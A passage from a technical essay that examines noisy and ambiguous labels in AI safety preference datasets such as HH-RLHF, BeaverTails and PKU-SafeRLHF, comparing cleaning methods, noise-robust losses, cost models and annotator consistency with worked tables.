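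On the full dataset, the benefit of cleaning depended on which labels were used for testing. Reward models trained on repaired labels were more stable and better overall when tested on GPT-4's labels, and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original workers. The model trained without repairs scored higher on the original validation labels. Wang and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the noise in the original labels, which is plausible. But the workers had used a different criterion for each of the two collections, and GPT-4 may have used only one. The paper's instructions for comparing answers with GPT-4 were to choose the response that is both more helpful and more harmless. If GPT-4 followed the same instructions when it relabelled the validation pairs, some of the labels treated as noise were correct by the workers' criterion.

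The team then trained policies with four versions of the reward model and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of a policy trained in the ordinary way. All four improved clearly on 100 red-teaming prompts and less on 100 helpfulness prompts. One version changed no labels and only added a margin, which requires a larger score gap when the preference is stronger, so the improvement can't come from repaired labels alone.

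### Smoothing and correcting the loss

A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can change the loss for all of them. Label smoothing mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite:

smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) + e L(rejected, chosen)

Here L(a, b) is the ordinary loss when a is the chosen answer and b the rejected one, and e is the suspected share of wrong labels. A noise-corrected loss subtracts the opposite label's loss instead of adding it:

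corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(chosen, rejected) − e L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

The first row below is the pair about the barking dog at the start of training, when the reward model scored the safe answer 0.6 below the unsafe one. The other rows show the same pair at larger gaps, with e set to 0.1:

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
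| −0.6 | 1.037 | 0.977 | 1.112 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.188 |
| 2.20 | 0.105 | 0.325 | −0.169 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.418 | −0.482 |

The smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20, where the model gives the label a probability of 0.9, and rises as the gap widens further. This stops the model from fitting a wrong label with near certainty, but it doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. On average, smoothing with e = 0.1 has the same effect as reversing a random 10 per cent of the labels.

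If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, the corrected loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on the correct labels, because the terms for the wrong order cancel out. Suppose annotators prefer the safe answer 90 per cent of the time, and flipping 10 per cent of the labels reduces this to 82 per cent. The ordinary loss then leads to a score gap of 1.52 and the smoothed loss to 1.13, while the corrected loss restores the original 2.20.

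This correction assumes that labels flip at a constant, known rate. It also gives each label more influence on training. The corrected loss has no minimum on a single pair, and with e = 0.4, each pair's weight in the training update is between 2 and 3, compared with 0 to 1 under the ordinary loss. A mislabelled pair therefore does more damage unless there are enough similar pairs to cancel it out.

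Zhang and colleagues tested both losses and their own method on 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on HH-RLHF with added random flips:

| Test | Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Smoothed | Corrected | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 70.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 56.4% | 61.1% |
| RewardBench | 0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
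| RewardBench | 20% | 65.8% | 69.3% | 69.2% | 76.2% |
| RewardBench | 40% | 64.4% | 57.2% | 62.8% | 74.4% |

With 40 per cent of HH-RLHF labels flipped, smoothing and correction did worse than the ordinary loss on both tests, even though the correction is designed for random flips. In the previous experiments on HH Golden, a corrected loss recovered most of the lost accuracy. The data may explain the difference. HH Golden's pairs are so easy that DPO ranked 98.9 per cent of them correctly without added noise, while HH-RLHF already has many close pairs and labelling errors. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong at random, flipping 40 per cent would bring the total to 45 per cent, leaving almost no signal to recover.

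Training two models together gave the best result in every row of the results table. On RewardBench, it beat the ordinary loss by 11.1 points without added flips and by 9.9 points with 40 per cent of labels flipped. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on added flips, and may come from errors already in HH-RLHF or from presenting easy pairs first. Removing either the exchange of data between the models or the easy-to-hard order lowered accuracy.

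Smoothing looked worse still when Zhang and colleagues trained policies with DPO. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to harmlessness prompts with reference answers. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 40 per cent, the policies' win rate fell from 65 to 61 per cent with ordinary DPO, but from 65 to 47 per cent with smoothed DPO. The win rate fell only from 73 to 71 per cent when two policies selected data for each other.

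### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods in their PrefCleanBench benchmark. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to imitate the chosen answers, and then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. One of the datasets, HH-RLHF, combined helpfulness and harmlessness data in both training and testing.

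These are the average rewards for some of the methods:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected answer: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected answer: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Weakest pairs, according to models trained on the dataset: remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
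| Weakest pairs, according to models trained on the dataset: reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Most of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six public reward models prefer the rejected answer: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote produced the highest reward on all four datasets, with gains of 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 0.14 on UltraFeedback and 0.33 on HelpSteer2. Five of the detection methods had one version that removed pairs and another that reversed them, and removal did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

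Yeh and Li tested the voting method of Wang and colleagues using eight reward models trained on the dataset, instead of ten. Reversing the weakest labels in HH-RLHF lowered the reward from 6.00 to 5.25. The two results can both be right, because Yeh and Li trained policies with DPO, while Wang and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of reward models. Reversals that improve a reward model's accuracy may therefore not improve a policy.

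The gain from majority voting on HH-RLHF is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared with all eight training methods and all five language models that Yeh and Li tried. On HelpSteer2, however, three of the five language models had a lower reward after cleaning. The noise-corrected version of DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, with a reward of 4.24 versus 6.00 on HH-RLHF.

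Some results for PKU-SafeRLHF are hard to explain. Removing only the pairs that all six models voted against reduced the reward from 6.32 to 3.27. The majority rule removed all of these pairs and others, yet raised the reward to 8.48. Unstable training may have affected these results as much as the labels did.

The prompt filter's success is more puzzling, because it kept fewer than 4 per cent of the HH-RLHF pairs and ignored both the answers and the labels, yet raised the reward more than cleaning with GPT-4o. When GPT-4o compared each policy with the one trained on uncleaned data, the prompt filter's policy won or tied 76 per cent of the time and the majority vote's policy 70.5 per cent. Because these figures include ties, an equally good policy would also score above 50 per cent. Every policy trained for one pass through its data, so cleaning also shortened the training. The comparison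 has no run with the same number of pairs removed at random, which would show how much of the gain comes from training on less data.

The policies' scores may also favour the voting method because the six voters and the scoring model are all public reward models and may score responses similarly. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and majority removal still did best in most cases. On UltraFeedback, however, one of these models gave the policy trained on uncleaned data the highest score. None of the results measures safety separately, since the instructions given to GPT-4o combine harmlessness, helpfulness and detail in one score.

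Yeh and Li's committee of six models removes a pair only if at least four of them vote against its label. If each vote were a coin toss when both answers are harmful, the committee would remove 34 per cent of such pairs. It would therefore keep more of them than a single judge, which Yeh and Li argue keeps about half because it has to pick one answer. They suggest that voting is better at removing these pairs, on the grounds that six models give mixed votes and so tend to remove them.

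Their explanation of why reversal fails is more convincing. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority had voted against and 50 that it had not. Many of the pairs voted against had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. The answers were generic or invented, and reversing the label could not improve either one.

### Leaving out labels during training

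Pan and colleagues combine detection and training in a method called SelectiveRM. It works on single answers with a label each, not on pairs. A frozen language model turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, the reward model predicts a score for it, and the method calculates the cost of matching every label with every prediction:

cost = squared distance between the two embeddings + loss of the label against the prediction

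The method matches a fixed share of the labels to the model's predictions for similar texts, choosing the matches with the least total disagreement (a problem called partial optimal transport). It then updates the model using only those matches and repeats the process with the new predictions. The best share to match was about 1 minus the noise rate, so with 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the method would leave out the 20 per cent that disagree most with the predictions.

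In tests with artificially flipped labels, SelectiveRM had a lower mean squared error than all the other methods tested. For the severity ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF, reduced to two classes, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057, while the next best method reached 0.062. A version that ignored the embeddings also reached 0.062, so most of the improvement came from leaving labels out. Policies trained with the better reward model became slightly safer. The safety score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

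These tests didn't include HH-RLHF, and a rating of one answer can't be ambiguous the way a preference between two answers can. If a developer split HH-RLHF pairs and applied SelectiveRM to them, it could leave out one of two contradictory labels, but the model's current predictions would determine which. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if correct labels are more consistent with similar texts than wrong ones are.

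SAFER, a method by Shi and colleagues, searches for preference pairs that give the reward model little information about safety. It uses 32 of the model's internal features, all of which GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. For each answer, it adds up the activations of the features that are more active in chosen answers across the dataset, subtracts the activations of those that are more active in rejected answers, and divides by the answer's length. The pair's safety score is the chosen answer's result minus the rejected answer's.

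In SAFER, Shi and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring pairs rather than relabelling them. This improved the reward model's safety score on RewardBench, but the original models already scored 92 and 95 per cent, so the improvement can't have exceeded about 8 and 5 points. In a separate experiment designed to damage the model, they reversed the labels of a small number of the highest-scoring pairs, which substantially reduced the safety score but had little effect on the score for ordinary chat.

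In principle, this score suits ambiguous pairs better than a vote on overall quality, because a pair of equally safe answers should score close to zero. But SAFER counts every feature that is more active in chosen answers as a sign of safety, including the one that GPT-4o described as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. If that description is right, a pair whose chosen answer promotes harm could get a high safety score and stay in the dataset.

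### What repairs do to ambiguous pairs

The table shows what each repair does when most pairs are ambiguous, using the invented surface feature from the sixth section, which agrees with 60 per cent of the labels regardless of safety. It starts from 100 pairs with the mix of safe and unsafe answers calculated for single-turn HH-RLHF. For each rule, it gives the lead, which is the percentage of labels the rule agrees with minus the percentage it contradicts. Smoothing and correction don't change any labels, but they change the first training update as if the leads had changed.

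| Repair | Pairs left | Lead of the safety rule | Lead of the surface rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6 | 20 |
| Reverse every inverted label | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| Smooth with e = 0.1 | 100 | 5 | 16 |
| Correct for 10% random flips | 100 | 8 | 25 |
| Reverse 20 labels that contradict the surface rule | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Remove pairs whose answers are both safe or both unsafe | 10 | 63 | 20 |
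| Also remove inverted pairs | 8 | 100 | 20 |

Reversing the label on the two egg answers from the first section makes the shorter one "chosen", but both answers are safe. Even reversing every inverted label in the data would raise the safety rule's lead only from 6 to 10 points. The voting models of Wang and colleagues ranked about 25 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs in the opposite order from their labels. If the whole dataset resembles the single-turn sample, inverted safety labels can account for at most 1.8 of those 25 percentage points.

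Smoothing and correction scale both leads by the same factor, so the surface feature stays just as strong relative to safety. Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing on pairs whose answers their models could barely distinguish, and it had almost no effect on accuracy.

Removing the ambiguous pairs is the only repair that makes safety the better predictor, but it requires a safety verdict on each answer and discards most of the data. Kumar and colleagues kept 11.8 per cent of their pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. They do not show that the filtering improved training, because every method in their main experiments used only the filtered data.

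Kumar and colleagues' appendix reports an experiment on a larger dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering either. They built 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails by matching answers labelled safe with answers labelled unsafe to the same prompt. After ordinary DPO on these pairs, a Llama 3 model gave harmful responses to an average of 72 per cent of prompts across three safety benchmarks, compared with about 24 per cent when the same model was trained on the much smaller filtered dataset. They suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier, but the two datasets also have different prompts, and BeaverTails contributed almost ten pairs per prompt. A fair test would train one model on all 92,840 original pairs, one on the 10,931 filtered pairs and one on 10,931 pairs drawn at random.

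### When a model checks the labels it learned from

Cleaning data with a model trained on the same labels can strengthen the model's biases, as the table shows in the row where the surface rule's lead rises to 60. Suppose the model has learned to prefer long answers. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, the model scores the rejected answer higher, and the developer reverses the 20 labels that conflict most with its scores. Length now predicts 80 per cent of the labels instead of 60, so the next model will rely on it more. If the developer cleans the test labels in the same way, measured accuracy will rise too, as it did in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues. Developers can instead check labels with public reward models or GPT-4o, which were not trained on those labels, but these models have their own biases and criteria.

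Detectors of this kind are also likely to discard the pairs that a safety reward model most needs. These include the pairs that reward models had to memorise in Verhoeven and colleagues' experiments, such as those where the chosen response is a refusal or a short answer. The detectors cannot distinguish correct labels on these pairs from mistakes.

Automated cleaning can also mistake minority judgements for errors. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators find a joke about an ethnic group more harmful than the alternative, and 70 per cent disagree. A reward model that fits all the labels learns a reward gap of 0.85 between the two responses, which reflects the disagreement. A detector that follows the majority can flag every minority label. Removing or reversing those labels makes the dataset unanimous, and the gap then grows for as long as training continues. Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning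 may remove minority viewpoints. They add that their benchmark can't measure how many correct labels each method discards, because it has no true labels to compare against, and they propose a test set with some labels verified by people.

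## Would different questions to annotators give clearer labels?

Nobody asked the workers who labelled harmless-base whether either answer was safe, so repairing the labels cannot recover that judgement. Annotators for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF labelled the safety of each answer individually before ranking it against others. Their labels show which pairs have two safe or two unsafe answers, although annotators still often disagree about how to rank such pairs.

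### A safety label, then two rankings

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took questions from Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and another safety dataset, and used a small language model, Alpaca-7B, to write several answers to each. More than 70 annotators labelled the answers in two stages. First, they read a question with one answer, checked the answer against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. Then they saw several answers to the same question, along with the safety labels, and ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, safe answers always had to rank above unsafe ones.

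Annotators were instructed to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness, so a detailed crime plan should rank above a vague one. For the burglary pair from the first section, they would label both answers unsafe and rank the more detailed one as more helpful and the other as less harmful.

Ji and colleagues first had annotators judge safety and rank the answers in one step. After two weeks, much of the ranking data was unusable because annotators and researchers had disagreed so often about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question. They disagreed, for instance, about whether a factual mistake makes an answer unsafe and how an assistant should discuss gun control. The researchers report that agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 per cent after they introduced the 14 categories and split the task into two stages.

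*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong et al., 2024) kept this design but used 19 categories and had people and a language model annotate together. It also added three severity levels. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm calls for professionals or the authorities, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Two unsafe answers can therefore get different labels before anyone compares them.

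Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, used the BeaverTails procedure over three rounds of training. For comparison, they also had annotators give a single overall preference on answers from the first round. The agreement rates between annotators were:

| Question | BeaverTails | Safe RLHF, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.7% | – |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.4% | 69.0% |
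| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.9% | 66.5% |
| Which answer is better overall? | – | 61.7% |

Asking annotators separate questions instead of a single one raised agreement by 5 to 7 percentage points. Annotators agreed far more about the safety label than about either ranking, even though guessing would produce about 50 per cent agreement on each question.

The agreement figure for the harm ranking is also less impressive than it looks, because the safety labels already determined the order of some pairs. In the first round of Dai and colleagues' data, both answers were unsafe in 43.7 per cent of 31,335 pairs and both were safe in 40.9 per cent. In the other 15.4 per cent, one answer was safe and the other unsafe. If annotators agreed on the order of all of those, they agreed on only about 60 per cent of the rest.

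### How the cost model finds its zero point

Dai and colleagues train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model on the harm rankings and safety labels. A cost model works like a safety reward model with the direction reversed, so a more harmful answer gets a higher score. Its loss for one pair is

loss = −ln σ(C_worse − C_better) − ln σ(s_worse × C_worse) − ln σ(s_better × C_better)

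Here C is an answer's cost, "worse" and "better" refer to the harm ranking, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two are sign terms, which are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

The table below applies this loss to three pairs from the first section. In every row, the worse answer's cost is 0.534 above the better one's, the same gap that the dog pair reached after two updates. The last three columns give the sum of the two sign terms:

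| Cost of worse answer | Cost of better answer | Pairwise term | Burglary: both unsafe | Dog: one unsafe | Egg: both safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.433 | −0.967 | 0.46 | 2.22 | 1.26 | 0.82 |
| 0.267 | −0.267 | 0.46 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.40 |
| 1.567 | 1.033 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 1.53 | 3.09 |

The pairwise term is 0.46 in every row, so training on the ranking alone would not favor any row. The sign terms differ between rows, and are lowest for the burglary pair when both costs are positive, for the egg pair when both are negative, and for the dog pair when one is positive and the other negative. The ranking still matters for the burglary pair because it keeps the answer about avoiding witnesses above the one that only names a tool.

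Dai and colleagues interpret each sign term as a comparison with an imaginary borderline answer whose cost is zero. Unsafe answers are more harmful than this one, and safe answers are less harmful. The zero point is the same for every prompt, so the model can no longer shift all the scores for one prompt without increasing its loss.

To test whether the sign terms were necessary, they trained another model on the harm rankings alone:

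| Model, first round | Ranks the pair correctly | Gives the right safety label |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings and safety labels | 74.5% | 95.6% |
| Rankings only | 69.5% | 55.4% |

If the test pairs had the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as the whole round, labelling every answer "unsafe" would be right 51 per cent of the time, so the model trained only on rankings had learned almost nothing about the label. Dai and colleagues also plotted the scores and found that safe and unsafe answers overlapped too much for any cut-off to separate them, so a badly placed cut-off does not explain the result.

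The 95.6 per cent accuracy is surprisingly high, because BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other only 82 per cent of the time. Each answer appears in several pairs, so if the team split the data by pair instead of by question, the model would have seen many of the test answers during training. Accuracy was about 85 per cent in the next two rounds, which included new attacks that the researchers wrote.

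### Whether the separate labels improved the trained models

Ji and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with several kinds of labels and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model:

| Labels used for training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rankings and safety labels | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Helpfulness rankings and harm categories, but no harm ranking | 74.0% | 64.5% |
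| One ranking that mixes both criteria | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Separate labels did much better than the mixed ranking, but the training method also differed, so the labels may not account for the whole improvement. With separate reward and cost models, training can increase the penalty for harm while the average cost is too high and relax it afterwards, which a single reward model doesn't allow. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiments, separate rankings beat a single ranking on harmlessness by 0.4 to 5.7 points for three language models, but Ji and colleagues again used a different training method for each type of ranking.

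The second row is a fairer comparison with the first, because both used the same reinforcement learning method. In the second row, 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm, replaced the cost model, and the highest probability served as the cost. The win rate on harmlessness was 18 points lower. Harm rankings therefore seem to provide information that category labels lack, such as how bad an unsafe answer is. A safety reward model needs the labels to set its zero point and the rankings to order the answers on either side.

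### How "safer" becomes "safe" again

The separate labels help only if developers use them. A developer who downloads just the harmlessness ranking has the same problem as with harmless-base, because when both answers in a pair are unsafe, the top-ranked one is still unsafe. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the preferred options in BeaverTails are harmful, which is close to the 43.7 per cent of first-round pairs in *Safe RLHF* where both answers were unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a model judge classified 82.2 per cent of the chosen answers as unsafe, as the second section explained.

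If a developer split the pairs from *Safe RLHF* into "safe" and "unsafe" answers, as the third section described for harmless-base, one label would be wrong in every pair with two safe or two unsafe answers:

| Round | Both safe | One of each | Both unsafe | Wrong labels after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40.9% | 15.4% | 43.7% | 42% |
| Second | 61.5% | 17.7% | 20.8% | 41% |
| Third | 83.0% | 11.1% | 5.9% | 44% |

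The answers became much safer between the rounds, but the share of wrong labels hardly changed, because pairs with two safe answers replaced pairs with two unsafe ones.

The harm ranking also measures more than harm. Under the BeaverTails guidelines, if two answers are about equally safe, the one with more advice, objective facts and legal or moral guidance counts as safer. This discourages curt refusals, a problem in Anthropic's early assistants (see the fourth section). But annotators then rank pairs of safe answers partly by detail, so a reward model could learn to treat length as a sign of safety.

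A "safe" label does not guarantee a good answer either. Chehbouni and colleagues ran their BERT classifier on the harmless conversations in BeaverTails, and it classified 19 per cent of the outputs as unhelpful. The figure is approximate because the classifier makes many mistakes, but a developer who wants examples of good refusals would still need the helpfulness ranking as well as the safety label.

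### Written rules and model judges

*Constitutional AI* used a language model instead of annotators to judge harm. The model was given a request, two answers and a principle from a written list, and the probability it assigned to each answer served as the label, which preserved some of the model's uncertainty. People still labeled the answers for helpfulness.

Written rules state the criterion, which resolves the main ambiguity in the painkiller pair. They also let developers relabel old data when their policy changes. But a rule for comparing answers still can't show whether either answer is safe, and a written criterion can also mix different qualities. For example, when Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge harm, their instructions listed "unhelpful" answers as harmful, a problem anyone can see by reading the instructions.

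Safety labels also depend on the policy behind them. BeaverTails labels a refusal of a harmful request as safe, but *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for applying new safety policies without retraining, notes that labels in many moderation datasets also depend on the intent of the request. The paper reports changing a small number of dataset labels to fit one written policy. A label changed for this reason wasn't necessarily wrong under the original policy.

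A classifier can appear inaccurate for the same reason. When Ji and colleagues tested OpenAI's Moderation API on PKU-SafeRLHF, it flagged only 5 per cent of the unsafe answers, although 96 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe. At the time, the API covered hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. PKU-SafeRLHF also covers fraud, privacy and copyright, so some of the unsafe answers the API did not flag were outside its policy.

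Model judges add errors of their own. In the check by Kumar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's errors were mostly unsafe answers labelled as safe. If one model labels a whole dataset, it will tend to repeat a mistake on every similar pair, which is content-dependent noise. A second annotator might correct the mistake, but asking the same model again won't. Judges can also favour longer answers or the answer in a certain position. Showing each pair in both orders can cancel the effect of position, but not of length.

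Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing its labels with human labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that high agreement means little if the people had no real opinion when they answered. It adds that the principles also depend on wording, since people may endorse "AI should be honest" more or less readily than "AI should not deceive users".

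### When there may be no judgement to record

All these methods assume that annotators have a preference and that the right question will reveal it. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this, citing survey research in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some annotators may have no opinion, some form one on the spot and would form a different one if the wording changed, and some misunderstand the task.

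In PRISM, where users rated chatbot answers, they found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same answer scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to the lack of any preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to problems with the task and one to a real but unsettled view. One user had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

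The data on judgements of harm come from *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of 150 prompts that 100 people each rated from 0 to 100. When one person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with bypassing a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, these cases come from only three pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

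The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote, with ratings above 50 counting as harmful. They compared votes drawn from all annotators with votes drawn from only the more consistent or only the less consistent half:

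| Annotators used | Labels that changed | Share of 150 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| More consistent half | 17 | 11.3% |
| Less consistent half | 11 | 7.3% |
| Both added together | 28 | 18.7% |

The 18.6 per cent seems to be the sum of the two changes, rounded down. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed only 17 labels, or 11.3 per cent. It would also raise the average rating by only about 6.6 points, not the 13.2 that the paper claims, because 13.2 is the difference between the two halves and filtering drops just one of them.

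Some labels would change even without a filter, because five annotators are a small panel. If 55 per cent of all annotators consider a prompt harmful, two random panels of five will reach different verdicts 48 per cent of the time. Repeating the draws reduces this problem, but comparing two random halves of the annotators would show how many changes are due to chance.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. For each annotator, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected in random groups of that person's ratings. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But the prompts in *PluriHarms* were chosen to range from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and uses the same range for every other theme, will have a ratio near 1 even if they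 would give exactly the same ratings a second time.

The less consistent half of the annotators also gave lower harm ratings on average, so removing them would make the labels stricter. This might reduce noise, but it might also exclude people who distinguish mild prompts from dangerous ones. The annotators rated prompts, not answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

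### Disagreement that lasts

Some disagreement comes from real differences between annotators, not from annotators contradicting themselves. *PluriHarms* recorded each annotator's demographic and psychological traits and found that methods that tailored predictions to the individual consistently did better, which would be hard to explain if annotators differed only by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the same kinds of traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't remove unreliable annotators by excluding a particular group.

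Asking annotators the same question again doesn't reveal whether they interpret it differently from one another. If one group understands "harmful" as "likely to injure someone" and another as "offensive", each annotator can answer consistently while the two groups disagree. A clearer question might resolve that disagreement. If annotators understand the question in the same way and still disagree about a joke, there is no single correct label for it in the dataset.

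The agreement rates in BeaverTails probably understate such differences. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. The annotators also followed guidelines that settled some controversial questions in advance, such as whether a strong opinion on a political topic is unsafe (the guidelines say it is). A more varied group without these rules would probably agree less than 82 per cent of the time.

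### What else the label could record

Developers could store every annotator's judgement instead of only the majority's, so that close and unanimous votes would not get the same label. But estimating the distribution reliably takes many judgements. If 60 per cent of annotators would choose a given label, the standard error of the estimated share is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. BeaverTails has an average of 3.3 safety judgements per answer. The distribution also doesn't show why annotators disagreed, which could be because two groups held firm views or because people were guessing.

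Allowing ties would help most with pairs of safe answers. The BeaverTails guidelines allow ties only when answers are completely equal, so annotators have to find a difference in nearly every pair. If annotators had marked every pair of safe answers in the single-turn HH-RLHF sample as equally harmless, the developer could train the model to give each answer in those pairs a probability of 0.5. The lead of the invented surface feature would then fall from 20 points to about 3, below the safety rule's 6. The developer could still use the same pairs for helpfulness, with a separate ranking.

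A tie is still ambiguous, because it could mean both answers are safe or both are equally dangerous. Annotators would need separate options for these two cases, or a safety label for each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option that doesn't count against the annotator. This option could prevent some guesses about medicine or chemistry, but an annotator who is confidently wrong about mixing bleach and ammonia would not use it.

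Annotators could also record the reason for each choice. A note such as "gives a dangerous dose" would make clear what the label on the painkiller pair means, and another annotator could check the note. Wu's experiment with swapped answers showed that reasons given afterwards are less reliable. Harm categories are more useful if annotators select them before ranking the answers, as in BeaverTails, because they then can't pick a category to justify the ranking.

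Developers could ask the same annotators some of the questions again to separate guesses from firm disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators don't just remember their answers. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. A reliable estimate of each annotator's consistency requires at least 15 to 20 repeated items.
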